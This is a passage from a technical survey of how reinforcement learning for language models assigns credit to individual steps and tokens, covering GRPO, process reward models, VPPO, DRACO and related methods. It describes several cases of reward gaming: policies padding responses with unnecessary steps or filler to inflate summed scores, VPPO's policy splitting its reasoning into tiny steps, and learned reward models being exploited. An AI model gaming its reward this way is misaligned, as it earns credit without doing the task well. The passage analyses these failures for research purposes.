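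A second test measured the tokens' effect on success. For each sampled token, the researchers generated 256 continuations from just after it and 256 from just before it, and compared the success rates. They divided the difference by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, because some of the continuations from before the token begin with that same token. On average, tokens that the update had made more likely had a more positive effect on success than tokens it had made less likely, in both successful and failed rollouts.

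The gap was small enough that the researchers plot its growth with batch size and group size in thousandths. When the chance of success is near one half, the difference between two averages of 256 continuations has a standard error of about 0.044, so the gap can be seen only by averaging over many tokens. Also, any roughly unbiased policy gradient should produce a gap in this direction, whether or not different positions are strongly coupled. The gap shrank, and sometimes became negative, when nearly all the rollouts in a batch had succeeded or nearly all had failed, which is more specific support for cancellation.

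The hypothesis also has a practical consequence for how training batches are put together. Many training systems split a large batch into mini-batches, update the policy on each in turn, and may put rollouts from the same prompt into different mini-batches. An early update can then use a prompt's successes without its failures, and the policy has changed before the failures are used. Cheng and colleagues tried two remedies: keeping all the rollouts for a prompt together, and collecting rollouts until successes and failures each made up a minimum share of the batch. The table gives average scores in per cent over six mathematics benchmarks.

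| Model | Standard GRPO | Prompts kept together | Rewards balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The opposite treatment, putting successes and failures into separate mini-batches, substantially lowered performance.

The largest gain, 7.2 points on the 7-billion-parameter model, is hard to interpret because training with standard GRPO collapsed. Much of the gain may come from preventing that collapse, which is useful but is not evidence of finer credit. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 points, and its scores fell on two of the six benchmarks. Balancing rewards also discards some rollouts, so more must be generated. The baseline did not include *DAPO*'s filter, which removes groups whose rewards are all equal, and balancing may have had some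 of the same effect. All the runs used mathematics problems with rewards of 1 or 0, where cancellation is easiest to arrange because responses divide clearly into successes and failures.

The experiments give good evidence that tokens influence one another across rollouts and that mixed groups matter, but much weaker evidence that this produces accurate credit for individual steps.

### What outcomes can reveal in principle

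Outcome rewards may contain more information about individual steps than they appear to, whether or not GRPO can extract it. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compared fixed datasets that give the true reward for each step of a rollout with fixed datasets that give only the total. They proved that learning from totals is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. The extra data needed may therefore grow like the square or cube of the number of steps, but not exponentially.

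The proof works by converting one kind of data into the other. The learner chooses a function that assigns a reward to every step, fitting it so that the predicted step rewards in each rollout add up as closely as possible to the observed total. It then fills in the missing step rewards and passes the data to any algorithm that needs them. For a policy π, the error in the predicted total reward is at most about

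H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of rollouts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails.

The quantity C, which expresses the *coverage* assumption, is the largest ratio between how often π takes some action in some state and how often the policy that generated the data does so. Suppose that a task has 20 steps with two actions at each, and that the state records only the number of the step. The data policy chooses at random, and π always takes the first action. At each step, π takes the first action twice as often as the data policy does, so C is 2. The ratio for whole sequences is about a million, because π always produces the same 20 actions and the data policy produces them about once in a million attempts. Many researchers had expected outcome supervision to depend on the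 ratio for whole sequences, but Jia and colleagues showed that the ratio for single actions is enough.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. Its simplest form requires the data to cover every policy that the learning algorithm might produce.

These conditions are hard to meet for language models. The state is the whole text so far, so the last state and action contain the entire response. This makes the two ratios equal, and the advantage of using the smaller one disappears. The theorem's comparison still holds, because the usual guarantees for process supervision depend on the same ratio, but both guarantees may require more data than anyone could collect. The guarantees become useful only if many different texts can count as the same state.

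Polynomial growth can also make the number of rollouts very large. For fixed C and fixed error, the number in the bound grows with the cube of H. If every token is a step, lengthening a response from 500 tokens to 23,000 multiplies that number by about 97,000. The bound is an upper limit, and the conversion may need far fewer rollouts.

The theorem's significance also depends on what "process reward" means. If the only reward is for a correct final answer, the true reward of every earlier step is zero, so a dataset of step rewards adds nothing to the totals and the equivalence is trivial. Labels for whether each step is valid, or for how much it raised the chance of success, give different information. The theorem covers validity labels only if the outcome reward is the sum of the validity scores, which a checker that looks only at the final answer doesn't compute.

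The result also doesn't show that GRPO attains the bound. GRPO gives each step the whole total reward, minus a baseline, rather than fitting a function that explains totals in terms of steps. Jia and colleagues conclude that if process supervision does better in practice, the likely cause is a limitation of the algorithms that learn from outcomes. Uniform credit could be one such limitation. The theorem therefore supports training on outcome data more strongly than it supports giving every step in a response the same credit.

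They also proved that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward when a trainer can check answers or generate continuations. Using a Q-function, which gives the expected final reward after each action, can instead lead to a worse policy.

In the five-step solution to 17 × 24, the step advantages add up to the final reward minus a starting value. That starting value is the same for every response to the prompt, so ranking responses by total advantage gives the same order as ranking them by final reward. This holds even if the values come from another policy, because the intermediate values still cancel.

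Q-values do not cancel in this way when they are summed. The five steps have Q-values of 0.7, 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0, which add up to 3.5. A cleaner solution with three steps and chances of success of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 would score 2.6. A response that wrote the decomposition, added three sentences of filler and then gave a wrong answer would get 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0 = 2.8, more than the clean solution. A policy trained to maximise this total could therefore raise its score by staying in promising positions without finishing. The problem comes from adding Q-values up as rewards, and does not arise when each Q-value is used only to weight its own token, as in the policy gradient.

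### Whole-response rewards without uniform credit

In *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) question the usual set-up, in which every token except the last has a reward of zero. This seems unrealistic because readers can often judge a response before its last word. They suppose instead that each token has a true but unknown reward, and that the score for the response is the sum of these. They prove that the trainer can still estimate the policy gradient without bias from the total alone.

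The proof extends the argument that uniform credit is right on average by treating the rewards already received as part of the baseline. He and colleagues conclude that GRPO, RLOO and PPO are all capable of "token-level modeling". They define this as having an unbiased gradient, so an algorithm can qualify without being able to identify which token in a given response was responsible for the reward.

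A trainer that uses only the total discards information about where in the response each reward arose. Suppose a detector takes 0.2 off the first rollout's reward at the slip, and the correct answer earns 1 at the end. Combining these into a single score gives every token 0.8. Keeping the penalty's location gives 0.8 to the tokens up to and including the slip, and 1.0 to the correction and the answer, which could not have caused the penalty. The two treatments are equal on average, but the second is less noisy. He and colleagues call them theoretically equivalent but say that keeping the location may help early in training.

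The theorem covers the basic formula, not all of GRPO as trainers use it. He et al. describe dividing by the standard deviation as roughly the same as changing the learning rate, but this description leaves out the difficulty bias.

Despite the title of their paper, they expect methods with a different baseline at each position to produce smoother updates. In reasoning tasks, a good partial response is much more likely to succeed than a bad one, and a single baseline for the whole group does not account for this. They suggest that PPO may therefore outperform GRPO if its critic has a good starting point. They also propose Token-Reinforced Policy Optimization (TRePO), which samples continuations from chosen positions and estimates the change in expected reward between them. This calculation uses only the final reward but gives different tokens different credit. Their argument thus supports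 whole-response *rewards* without settling how the trainer should distribute them across tokens.

### Is GRPO secretly a process reward model?

In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) make the stronger claim that GRPO already scores steps. They consider rollouts that begin with exactly the same tokens. Suppose rollouts 1, 2 and 3 for 17 × 24 open with the same decomposition and rollout 4 takes another approach. The first three receive rewards of 1, 0 and 1, which average 2/3. One could treat this average as a process reward for the decomposition. Subtracting the group's mean reward of 1/2 then gives each copy of the decomposition an advantage of 1/6.

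GRPO instead gives the three copies advantages of +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Because the copies are the same tokens after the same text, their gradients are identical, so only the sum of the weights matters. That sum is 0.5 under either rule, since 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. The covariance signal for a feature found in rollouts 1, 2 and 3 is also 0.5.

Sullivan and Koller prove that this equality holds for every shared opening in a group, including openings that later branch. In effect, each opening gets a value estimated from its continuations in the group. The proof assumes one update per batch and *DAPO*'s equal weighting of tokens. It would not hold under GRPO's original averaging, because of the length bias.

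To see how often openings overlap in practice, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems. All but twelve of 6,700 groups of six rollouts (99.8 per cent) contained some overlap, as did all 1,100 groups of 36. The overlap grew longer as training progressed and the policy's responses became more alike.

The 99.8 per cent figure counts any shared opening, even a single token. After a rollout separates from all the others, every remaining token still gets the rollout's own outcome. The slip and its correction therefore get the same hidden process reward if no other rollout shares the text up to that point. An opening shared by only two rollouts has an estimated value of 0, 0.5 or 1, which is a very rough measurement. The theorem is useful because it describes exactly what GRPO's sums already contain, but rewriting the sums adds no information.

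Sullivan and Koller also argue that GRPO is flawed because it counts an opening shared by three rollouts three times. If the opening's average reward is low, this triple weight makes the update lower its probability more, even if one of the three rollouts has the highest reward in the group. They tested this with the small language model GPT-2 on a tree of left and right turns, in which one path earned the top reward, the paths most similar to it earned negative rewards, and all others earned 0.7. Models trained with GRPO often found the best path and then stopped taking it. Sullivan and Koller's variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it. Models trained with λ-GRPO ended up on the best path more often in all six configurations.

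The repeated counting is correct for the policy gradient, however, because the gradient is an average over rollouts, and a token that appears in three rollouts should count three times. And if most continuations of an opening fail under the current policy, the opening's advantage really is negative. Dividing by the count gives rare continuations a larger share of the weight than their probability. This may improve exploration, but it biases the gradient.

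On five mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 55.8 per cent with λ-GRPO and 48.4 per cent with standard GRPO when there was no penalty for drifting from the reference model. With the penalty, the averages were 57.4 and 53.9 per cent. The first comparison overstates the benefit of λ-GRPO, because standard GRPO had lowered the model's accuracy from 51.8 per cent before training. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, λ-GRPO averaged 10.0 per cent against 8.4 for standard GRPO in one setting, and 9.7 against 10.0 in the other. In all four comparisons, λ-GRPO reached a higher peak on held-out training problems in fewer steps. It added about ten seconds of computation or less to each run, but the evidence comes from two very small models and one training set.

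### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models (PRMs) early in the development of DeepSeek-R1 and gave three reasons for abandoning them. Small steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, they wrote that a learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, so they would have to keep retraining it, which would take more computation and complicate the system.

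The first two reasons apply only to judging steps, but the third also applies to judging whole responses. For reasoning tasks, the team avoided all neural reward models, including those that score whole responses, and relied on rules such as checking a boxed answer or running a program against tests. When it later used learned reward models for general helpfulness and safety, it confined them to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training with the preference model could lead to reward hacking. This experience favours scores that are hard to exploit, and it counts against step-level credit only where a learned judge assigns that credit.

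The team also tried to imitate AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by combining search with a model that estimates the value of a position. Their version searched over parts of an answer. There were too many possible continuations to explore, and limiting them left the search stuck in poor solutions. It was also hard to train a value model accurate enough to guide the search. This failure is more relevant to attempts to estimate the chance of success partway through a response, although the team was testing a whole search procedure, not just a different way to weight tokens.

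*DeepSeek-R1* gives no scores for the runs with process reward models, so readers can't tell how far those runs fell short or how hard the team tried to improve them. The researchers found the models useful for ranking finished responses and guiding search, but judged the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the added computation. They state that their failed attempts don't rule out producing good reasoning models with these approaches.

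Their simpler method also took a lot of computation to succeed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 responses each, about 5.3 million responses in all, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response and later 65,536. The results also depended on the base model. In early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer, whereas larger models improved substantially. But a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, so size was not the only factor.

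## The case for judging each step

An outcome reward gives the first rollout for 17 × 24, which contains a slip and its correction, the same score as a solution with no mistakes, because both end in 408. A process reward model (PRM), which scores each step, can mark the slip as an error even though the final answer is right. DeepSeek's researchers found that the steps were hard to label and the models easy to exploit. Other groups have kept working on PRMs, changing where the labels come from and how much training relies on the scores.

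The early case for PRMs rested on a distinction between errors in the final answer and errors in the reasoning that leads to it. Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that outcome-based training needed few labels to lower the rate of wrong answers. Feedback on the steps, or something that approximated it, helped lower the rate of faulty reasoning. They recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere, such as in teaching, where the steps matter in themselves.

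### How people and models label steps

Human markers often look for the first significant error. *AutoPRM* (2024), following Uesato and colleagues, defines this as a step whose reasoning is wrong, or one that must be revised before the correct solution can be reached. The steps before the error count as correct and the rest as incorrect.

Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, scaled up human marking of individual steps. Markers labelled a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, and negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable. A neutral label let the researchers postpone deciding how to treat ambiguous steps. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems.

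Lightman and colleagues chose solutions that would not waste markers' time on obvious mistakes. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) reports that only about 5 per cent of the data came from randomly sampled solutions. For the rest, the current PRM ranked several candidates, and markers saw the wrong solutions it had ranked highest. The researchers retrained the PRM several times while collecting the data, but collection was too expensive for them to test these choices at scale. All the solutions came from one model, so a PRM trained on them may be less reliable on another model's mistakes.

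Sampling can replace the markers. Math-Shepherd, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, has a model complete a solution several times from the end of each step and checks the final answers. The step's label is either the share of completions that succeed, or 1 if any succeeds and 0 if none does. The second label can miss errors that are recoverable. In the invented figures for 17 × 24, a completion that starts just after the slip succeeds 20 per cent of the time. With eight completions, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83 per cent, so the slip would usually be labelled a good step.

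OmegaPRM, which Luo and colleagues introduced the same year, uses fewer samples by looking for the error with a binary search. It samples completions from the middle of a failed solution. If any succeed, it searches the second half, and otherwise the first. A sixteen-step solution then needs about four tests instead of sixteen. The search looks for the point from which the model can no longer recover, which may come well after the first false statement.

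PRIME, short for Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards, needs no step labels at all. Cui and colleagues published it in 2025. It trains a second language model, with probabilities π_φ, on outcome labels alone, and defines the reward of a whole response as

r(y) = β log [π_φ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π_ref is a fixed reference model and β is a scaling constant. Training raises this number for correct responses and lowers it for incorrect ones. Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the reward splits into a score for each token:

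rₜ = β log [π_φ(yₜ | earlier text) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier text)]

If β is 0.1 and a token has a probability of 0.2 under the reference model and 0.3 under the trained model, the token's score is 0.1 × log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.04.

A short calculation shows what these scores measure. Suppose the reference model completes a partial response many times, and take the average of exp(r/β) over the completions. This is the product of the probability ratios of the tokens written so far, multiplied by the average product of the ratios still to come. The second factor equals 1, because weighting π_φ/π_ref by π_ref leaves π_φ, whose values over all completions add up to 1. The running total of the token scores is therefore

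r₁ + … + rₜ = β log (average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions)

This is a kind of value that gives extra weight to the best completions, and each token's score is the change in that value. The identity holds for any π_φ, trained or untrained, so it is not evidence that a particular score is accurate. A practical advantage is that the trainer can keep updating the reward model on new rollouts using only their outcomes. However, this means running and updating a second model alongside the policy.

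According to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), PRMs were usually classifiers trained to separate correct steps from incorrect ones, but models that write a critique alongside a score have since become popular.

More recent work often takes the labels from other models or from software. *PRO-Step* (2026), a method for models that search documents before answering, uses labels from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. On 50 rollouts that the researchers also labelled themselves, agreement was 84 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller must decide whether a thought adds anything useful.

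*LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses no learned judge. It argues that PRMs bring back the opacity and exploitability that programmatic checks had removed from outcome rewards. Instead, it uses ordinary code to check each step against a rule derived from the declared type of the step's operation. This method needs no step labels, but the steps must be written as typed operations.

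### Correctness, chance of success and progress

These methods' scores measure different things. The table shows four possible scores for the first rollout, using the same invented chances of success as before.

| Step | Correct in itself | Before the first error | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Good decomposition | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| 2. Filler | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
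| 3. Slip | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4. Slip caught | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| 5. Answer | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.1 |

The first-error rule counts both the correction and the right answer as incorrect because they follow an error. That may suit solutions that never revisit earlier steps, but it poorly describes a reasoning model that checks and revises its work. Scoring steps by the chance of success gives the filler the same 0.7 as the decomposition, only because it comes at a promising point. Scoring them by progress, the change in the chance of success, distinguishes the two.

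Judging a step by its correctness can also give a different result from judging it by its progress. A true statement makes negative progress if it leads the policy into a method it can't finish, and a lucky guess makes positive progress. Zhang warns against treating plausibility, predictive value and causal contribution as one unspecified "credit", and considers the scores of PRMs and other judges proxies until someone has calibrated them against continuations or interventions.

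*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) argues that a process reward should measure progress, the change a step makes in the chance of success, and that this chance should be estimated with a separate policy, the *prover*. This might help on hard problems. If the current policy almost never solves a problem, a good opening may raise its chance of success only from 0.01 to 0.02, which is too small a change to detect with a few samples. The same opening might raise a somewhat stronger prover's chance from 0.2 to 0.5. A prover that always succeeds would be useless, because no step would change its chance of success.

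Setlur and colleagues trained verifiers to predict progress under such provers. When these verifiers guided a search over solutions, accuracy was more than 8 per cent higher than with models that score only whole responses, and the search used compute 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. These results predate current reasoning models, but the difference between a partial solution that is likely to succeed and a step that makes success more likely still matters for how a trainer uses step scores.

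### Step scores inside GRPO

The process-supervised variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* gives token t of rollout i the advantage

Âᵢ,ₜ = Σ (normalised scores of the steps that end at or after token t)

Suppose the judge scores each step in the four rollouts 1 if it is correct in itself and 0 if it isn't. Of the 15 steps, 12 are correct, so the mean score is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Normalizing the scores gives a correct step (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = +0.5 and an incorrect one (0 − 0.8)/0.4 = −2.

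| Rollout | Final answer | Step scores | Advantage at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, −0.5, −1.0, +1.0, +0.5 |
| 2 | Wrong | 1, 1, 0 | −1.0, −1.5, −2.0 |
| 3 | Right | 1, 1, 1 | +1.5, +1.0, +0.5 |
| 4 | Wrong | 1, 1, 1, 0 | −0.5, −1.0, −1.5, −2.0 |

In the first rollout, the mistake now gets −1.0 and its correction +1.0, whereas outcome-based GRPO gave both the same weight. But the sum also makes each step's advantage depend on every step that follows. The first three steps of rollout 4 are correct but get negative advantages because of a later error.

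The policy now learns to maximise the sum of the judge's normalised scores, which gives it an incentive to pad its solutions. If rollout 3 contained three more true but unnecessary steps, the group would have 18 steps, and each correct one would score +0.45. The advantage of rollout 3's first step would rise from 1.5 to about 2.7, although the solution would be no better.

If a trainer adds up progress scores without normalising them, the sum from any step to the end telescopes to the final reward minus the chance of success just before that step. For the slip, this is 1 − 0.7 = +0.3. The later recovery cancels the blame, so the weight no longer reflects the judge's finding that the slip lowered the chance of success by 0.5. The weight is still right on average over many rollouts, but it is again based on the outcome, with a better baseline.

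When the progress scores are accurate for the current policy, it is better to weight each step by its own score alone, which gives the slip −0.5 every time. This works because progress is already an advantage, while correctness is a reward that the policy can accumulate. The choice between summing the scores and using each one alone matters more when they come from a separate prover. Summing them still leaves the average gradient unchanged, by the same cancellation that lets advantages serve as process rewards, but weighting each step by its own score steers the policy towards steps that help the prover.

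### Penalising from the error onwards

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, propose Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), which uses a PRM only to find the first wrong step in a failed rollout. The steps before it are the "good prefix". The paper argues that nobody knows the true numerical score for most steps, but that the location of the first error has a definite answer, which researchers already use to test PRMs.

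In 3,000 failed rollouts from training, 88 per cent had at least one correct step before the first error, and this correct prefix made up 34 per cent of the steps on average. The researchers then took prefixes from failed attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and sampled 32 continuations from each. For eight problems that the model had failed in all 32 ordinary attempts, at least one prefix led to a right answer. However, the comparison favours the prefixes, because a problem with 32 failed attempts can supply up to 32 prefixes and therefore up to 1,024 continuations. The model might have solved some of the eight with that many fresh attempts.

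VPPO gives every token of a correct rollout a reward of 1. In a failed rollout, the tokens of the good prefix get α, which the researchers set to 0.5, and the rest get 0. To compute the baseline, VPPO averages the token rewards within each rollout, then averages those means over the group. It does not divide by the standard deviation.

Suppose that two of four rollouts succeed and that the good prefix covers half the tokens in each failure. The baseline is (1 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.25)/4 = 0.625. Each token in a correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.375, and each token after an error gets −0.625. Tokens in the good prefixes get −0.125, so they are still penalized, though much less than the tokens after the error. With these prefix lengths, the good prefix gets a positive advantage under VPPO only if fewer than a third of the rollouts succeed. For stronger models, the researchers recommend raising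 any negative advantage on a good prefix to zero.

The gain is clearest when every rollout fails. The baseline is then 0.25, so the prefixes get +0.25 and the rest get −0.25, whereas GRPO would provide no learning signal. However, VPPO doesn't use the judge on correct rollouts, so the mistake in the first rollout gets the same +0.375 as its correction.

According to a theorem in the paper, learning from outcomes in a simplified tree of reasoning with H steps and few correct paths takes at least about 2^H/H samples, while learning with the prefix reward takes about H, apart from logarithmic factors. For 20 steps, that is roughly 52,000 samples against 20. This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, who found no exponential gap, because their step rewards added up to the outcome. The prefix reward credits the sound part of a failed solution, which is information the outcome doesn't contain.

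The experiments used three Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, GRPO scored 33.7, 36.6 and 42.9 per cent on the three models, and VPPO scored 35.4, 38.0 and 44.8. Two earlier ways of using step judgements did worse than VPPO on every model. One mixed the average PRM score with the outcome and scored below GRPO on all three. The other rewarded failed responses according to their share of correct steps and beat GRPO only on the instruction-tuned model, by 0.2 points. Both reduced the step judgements to a single number for the whole response, so the comparison suggests that knowing where the error lies is useful only if the update keeps that information.

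VPPO also led to padding. The policy had to number its steps, and when the entire good prefix was rewarded, it learned to split its reasoning into many small steps. Each error then fell in a shorter step, so more of the text before it earned the reward. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding the reward from the last part of the prefix, a stretch as long as the prompt. They say that this length worked best in their tests but is unlikely to be best everywhere, and that the method still depends on numbered steps.

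### Rubrics for agents

In many agent tasks, no program can check the result, and it is often unclear whether a single action is correct. Developers then use a *rubric*, a list of written criteria that a judge model applies. Two methods from 2026 use such criteria to assign credit to individual steps.

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent without telling it or the judge that grades it whether it completed its task. The judge writes criteria from the task description and from what each rollout did, and drops any criterion that no rollout failed. It then marks each rollout on the remaining criteria and names the steps responsible for each verdict. A rollout with p passes and f failures gets a reward of (p − f)/(p + f), which GRPO converts into an advantage A in the usual way.

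DRACO redistributes this advantage over the steps. The quality Q of a step is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it, and a step that no criterion cites gets the average quality. The step's weight w is Q if A is positive or zero, and 1 − Q if A is negative. If step j has nⱼ tokens and all the steps together have N, each of its tokens gets

aⱼ = A × N × wⱼ / (nⱼ × sum of all the weights)

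For example, take a rollout with A = +1 and three steps of 100, 100 and 200 tokens, with qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Each token in these steps gets a weight of +2.67, +1.33 or 0, respectively. Summed over all the tokens, the weights total 400, the same as under GRPO. Since no step in a rollout with a positive advantage can get a negative weight, DRACO could give the slip in 17 × 24 zero weight there but couldn't discourage it.

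Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps with 457 functions. They used AppWorld's hidden tests only for evaluation. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Training | Normal tasks | Harder tasks with unseen apps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 |
| Outcome reward, uniform credit | 80.0 | 59.9 |
| Fixed rubric, uniform credit | 81.1 | 60.5 |
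| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 |
| New rubric for each task, uniform credit | 82.1 | 59.3 |
| New rubric for each task, step credit (DRACO) | 85.3 | 61.5 |

Step credit added 3.2 points on the normal tasks when the criteria were specific to the task, and 0.8 when they were general. A general criterion may give the judge little reason to single out one step. On the harder tasks, the full method was only 1.0 point ahead of the simplest rubric. The repeated tests used the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs. Gandhi and colleagues also point out that better task scores don't establish that credit reached the right steps.

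Agents that write research reports pose a different problem, because a web page can be relevant and still tell the agent nothing new. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records the evidence that the rollout has already found for each rubric item. When the agent opens a page, a judge compares it with the record and gives each item 0 for no new support, 0.2 for partial support or 0.5 for strong support. A search earns the credit of the pages that the agent later opens from its results, plus 0.1 for each item that the snippets of unopened results support. No turn can earn more than 1 in total.

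The trainer normalises these credits over all the research turns in the group and adds them to the outcome advantage. Suppose the credits have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A page worth 0.7 gets +1.0, and a page worth 0 because it repeats known evidence gets −0.75. In a rollout with an outcome advantage of +0.5, the two pages' weights are +1.5 and −0.25. Unlike DRACO, this method can discourage a wasted step in a successful rollout.

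An agent built on Qwen3-8B averaged 61.7 on four report-writing benchmarks, against 58.2 for GRPO with the same starting point, training data and outcome reward. Removing the turn credit lowered the average score on three of the benchmarks by 3.5 points. Removing only the record of earlier evidence lowered it by 3.0, so most of the benefit came from not rewarding the same finding twice. Removing the outcome advantage from the research turns lowered it by 2.3, which suggests that the two signals complement each other.

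Zhu and colleagues also tried passing later credits back to earlier turns, shrinking them by 5 per cent per turn, and the average fell from 61.7 to 59.9. This fits the reasoning about progress scores, since credit for new evidence already measures what a turn added, and adding later credits mixes in what other turns contributed. But passing a page's credit back to the specific search that found it raised the average from 59.7 to 60.4.

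### From criteria to tokens

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) applies the idea to instructions with several constraints, such as a required opening or a forbidden word. Simple rules or a judge model check whether the response meets each constraint. A second model, the *discriminator*, then predicts how relevant each token is to that result, from 0 to 1. A token's score is its relevance if the response meets the constraint, and minus its relevance if it doesn't.

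The trainer can normalise these scores across all the tokens of all the responses in a group, or separately within each response. For example, if the constraint is that the whole response must be in capital letters, every token is fully relevant. If a response of 100 tokens complies and one of 300 doesn't, each token in the first scores +1 and each token in the second scores −1. Normalising across the two responses gives a mean of −0.5, and the tokens get +1.73 and −0.58. These values repeat the comparison between responses and make it depend on their lengths. Within each response, all the scores are equal, so normalising there doesn't distinguish between tokens, and the comparison between responses is left to the ordinary response-level advantage.

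When a constraint forbids a word, the scores differ between tokens in the same response. If a response of 100 tokens contains the word once, that token scores −1 and the others 0. Normalising within the response gives −9.95 for the forbidden word and +0.10 for each of the other tokens. These values add up to zero, so they supply only intra-rollout credit. The method averages them over all the constraints, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds the response-level advantage, which supplies the inter-rollout credit. Larger multipliers made the results worse.

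The within-response comparison sets a token against its neighbours, not against the other tokens the policy could have written in its place, so it isn't an advantage in the policy-gradient sense. Its average also includes the token itself and everything after it, so the proof that baselines add no bias doesn't apply. Experiments therefore have to show whether it helps. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed in full, averaged over four benchmarks.

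| Model | No token credit | Normalised across responses | Normalised within each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4 | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 53.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 50.6 | 51.9 | 53.1 |

Token scores from a discriminator helped when the trainer compared tokens within a response. When the trainer normalised the scores across responses instead, both Qwen models did slightly worse than with no token scores. The quality of the scores also mattered, since random token weights lowered Qwen3-4B's result on the IFEval benchmark from 83 to 70 per cent.

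### Who judges, and at what price

None of the four methods from 2026 needs people to mark steps during training, but each needs at least one extra model.

| Method | Source of the judgement | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| VPPO, Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a trained PRM | About 1.1 times GRPO's running time per training step |
| DRACO, Gandhi and colleagues | GPT-5.4, or the policy itself | $1,607 per 100 training steps, or $316 with self-judging |
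| Dr.Credit, Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | About 29 judging tasks per rollout, but 14.9 per cent less training time than GRPO |
| *Rubrics to Tokens* | DeepSeek-V3 and fixed rules for the verdicts, a 3- or 4-billion-parameter discriminator for the tokens | 8.5 per cent more GPU hours than without the discriminator |

VPPO's figure excludes training the PRM, since its researchers used an existing one. The 8.5 per cent for *Rubrics to Tokens* includes running the discriminator, but not using other language models to generate and annotate its 62,714 training examples.

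Training took 64 hours with Dr.Credit, against 75 with GRPO, partly because rollouts became shorter. The agent went from 13.2 turns per rollout to 7.8 during training, which reduced the time spent on generating and updating. These hours measure elapsed time rather than total computing, because the judge ran on separate machines or through outside services while other rollouts were still in progress.

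DRACO costs about 17 cents per rollout, with 96 rollouts in each training step. Letting the policy judge its own rollouts cut the cost to a fifth and still gave 81.1 per cent on AppWorld's normal tasks, slightly more than training on the true outcomes but 4.2 points less than using GPT-5.4 as the judge. Self-judging tends to be too lenient. When the researchers had the policy repeat GPT-5.4's assessments with one quick call each, it passed 30.4 per cent of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, and failed only 1.3 per cent of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. For the training run, they therefore had the policy judge each criterion three times and counted a pass only if all three verdicts were passes.

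## The case for estimating success from partial responses

Unlike the checker that marks final answers, a judge model needs criteria for what makes a good step. Some researchers therefore derive intra-rollout credit from the outcome reward. They estimate the policy's chance of success at several points in a response and credit each step with the change in that estimate, as in the table of step advantages for 17 × 24. The estimates come from a critic or from sampled continuations.

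### How PPO uses a critic

The critic in PPO reads the text so far and outputs one number, V̂, its prediction of the final reward. Training moves these predictions closer to the rewards that rollouts actually earn. For each token, PPO computes the *temporal-difference error*:

δₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

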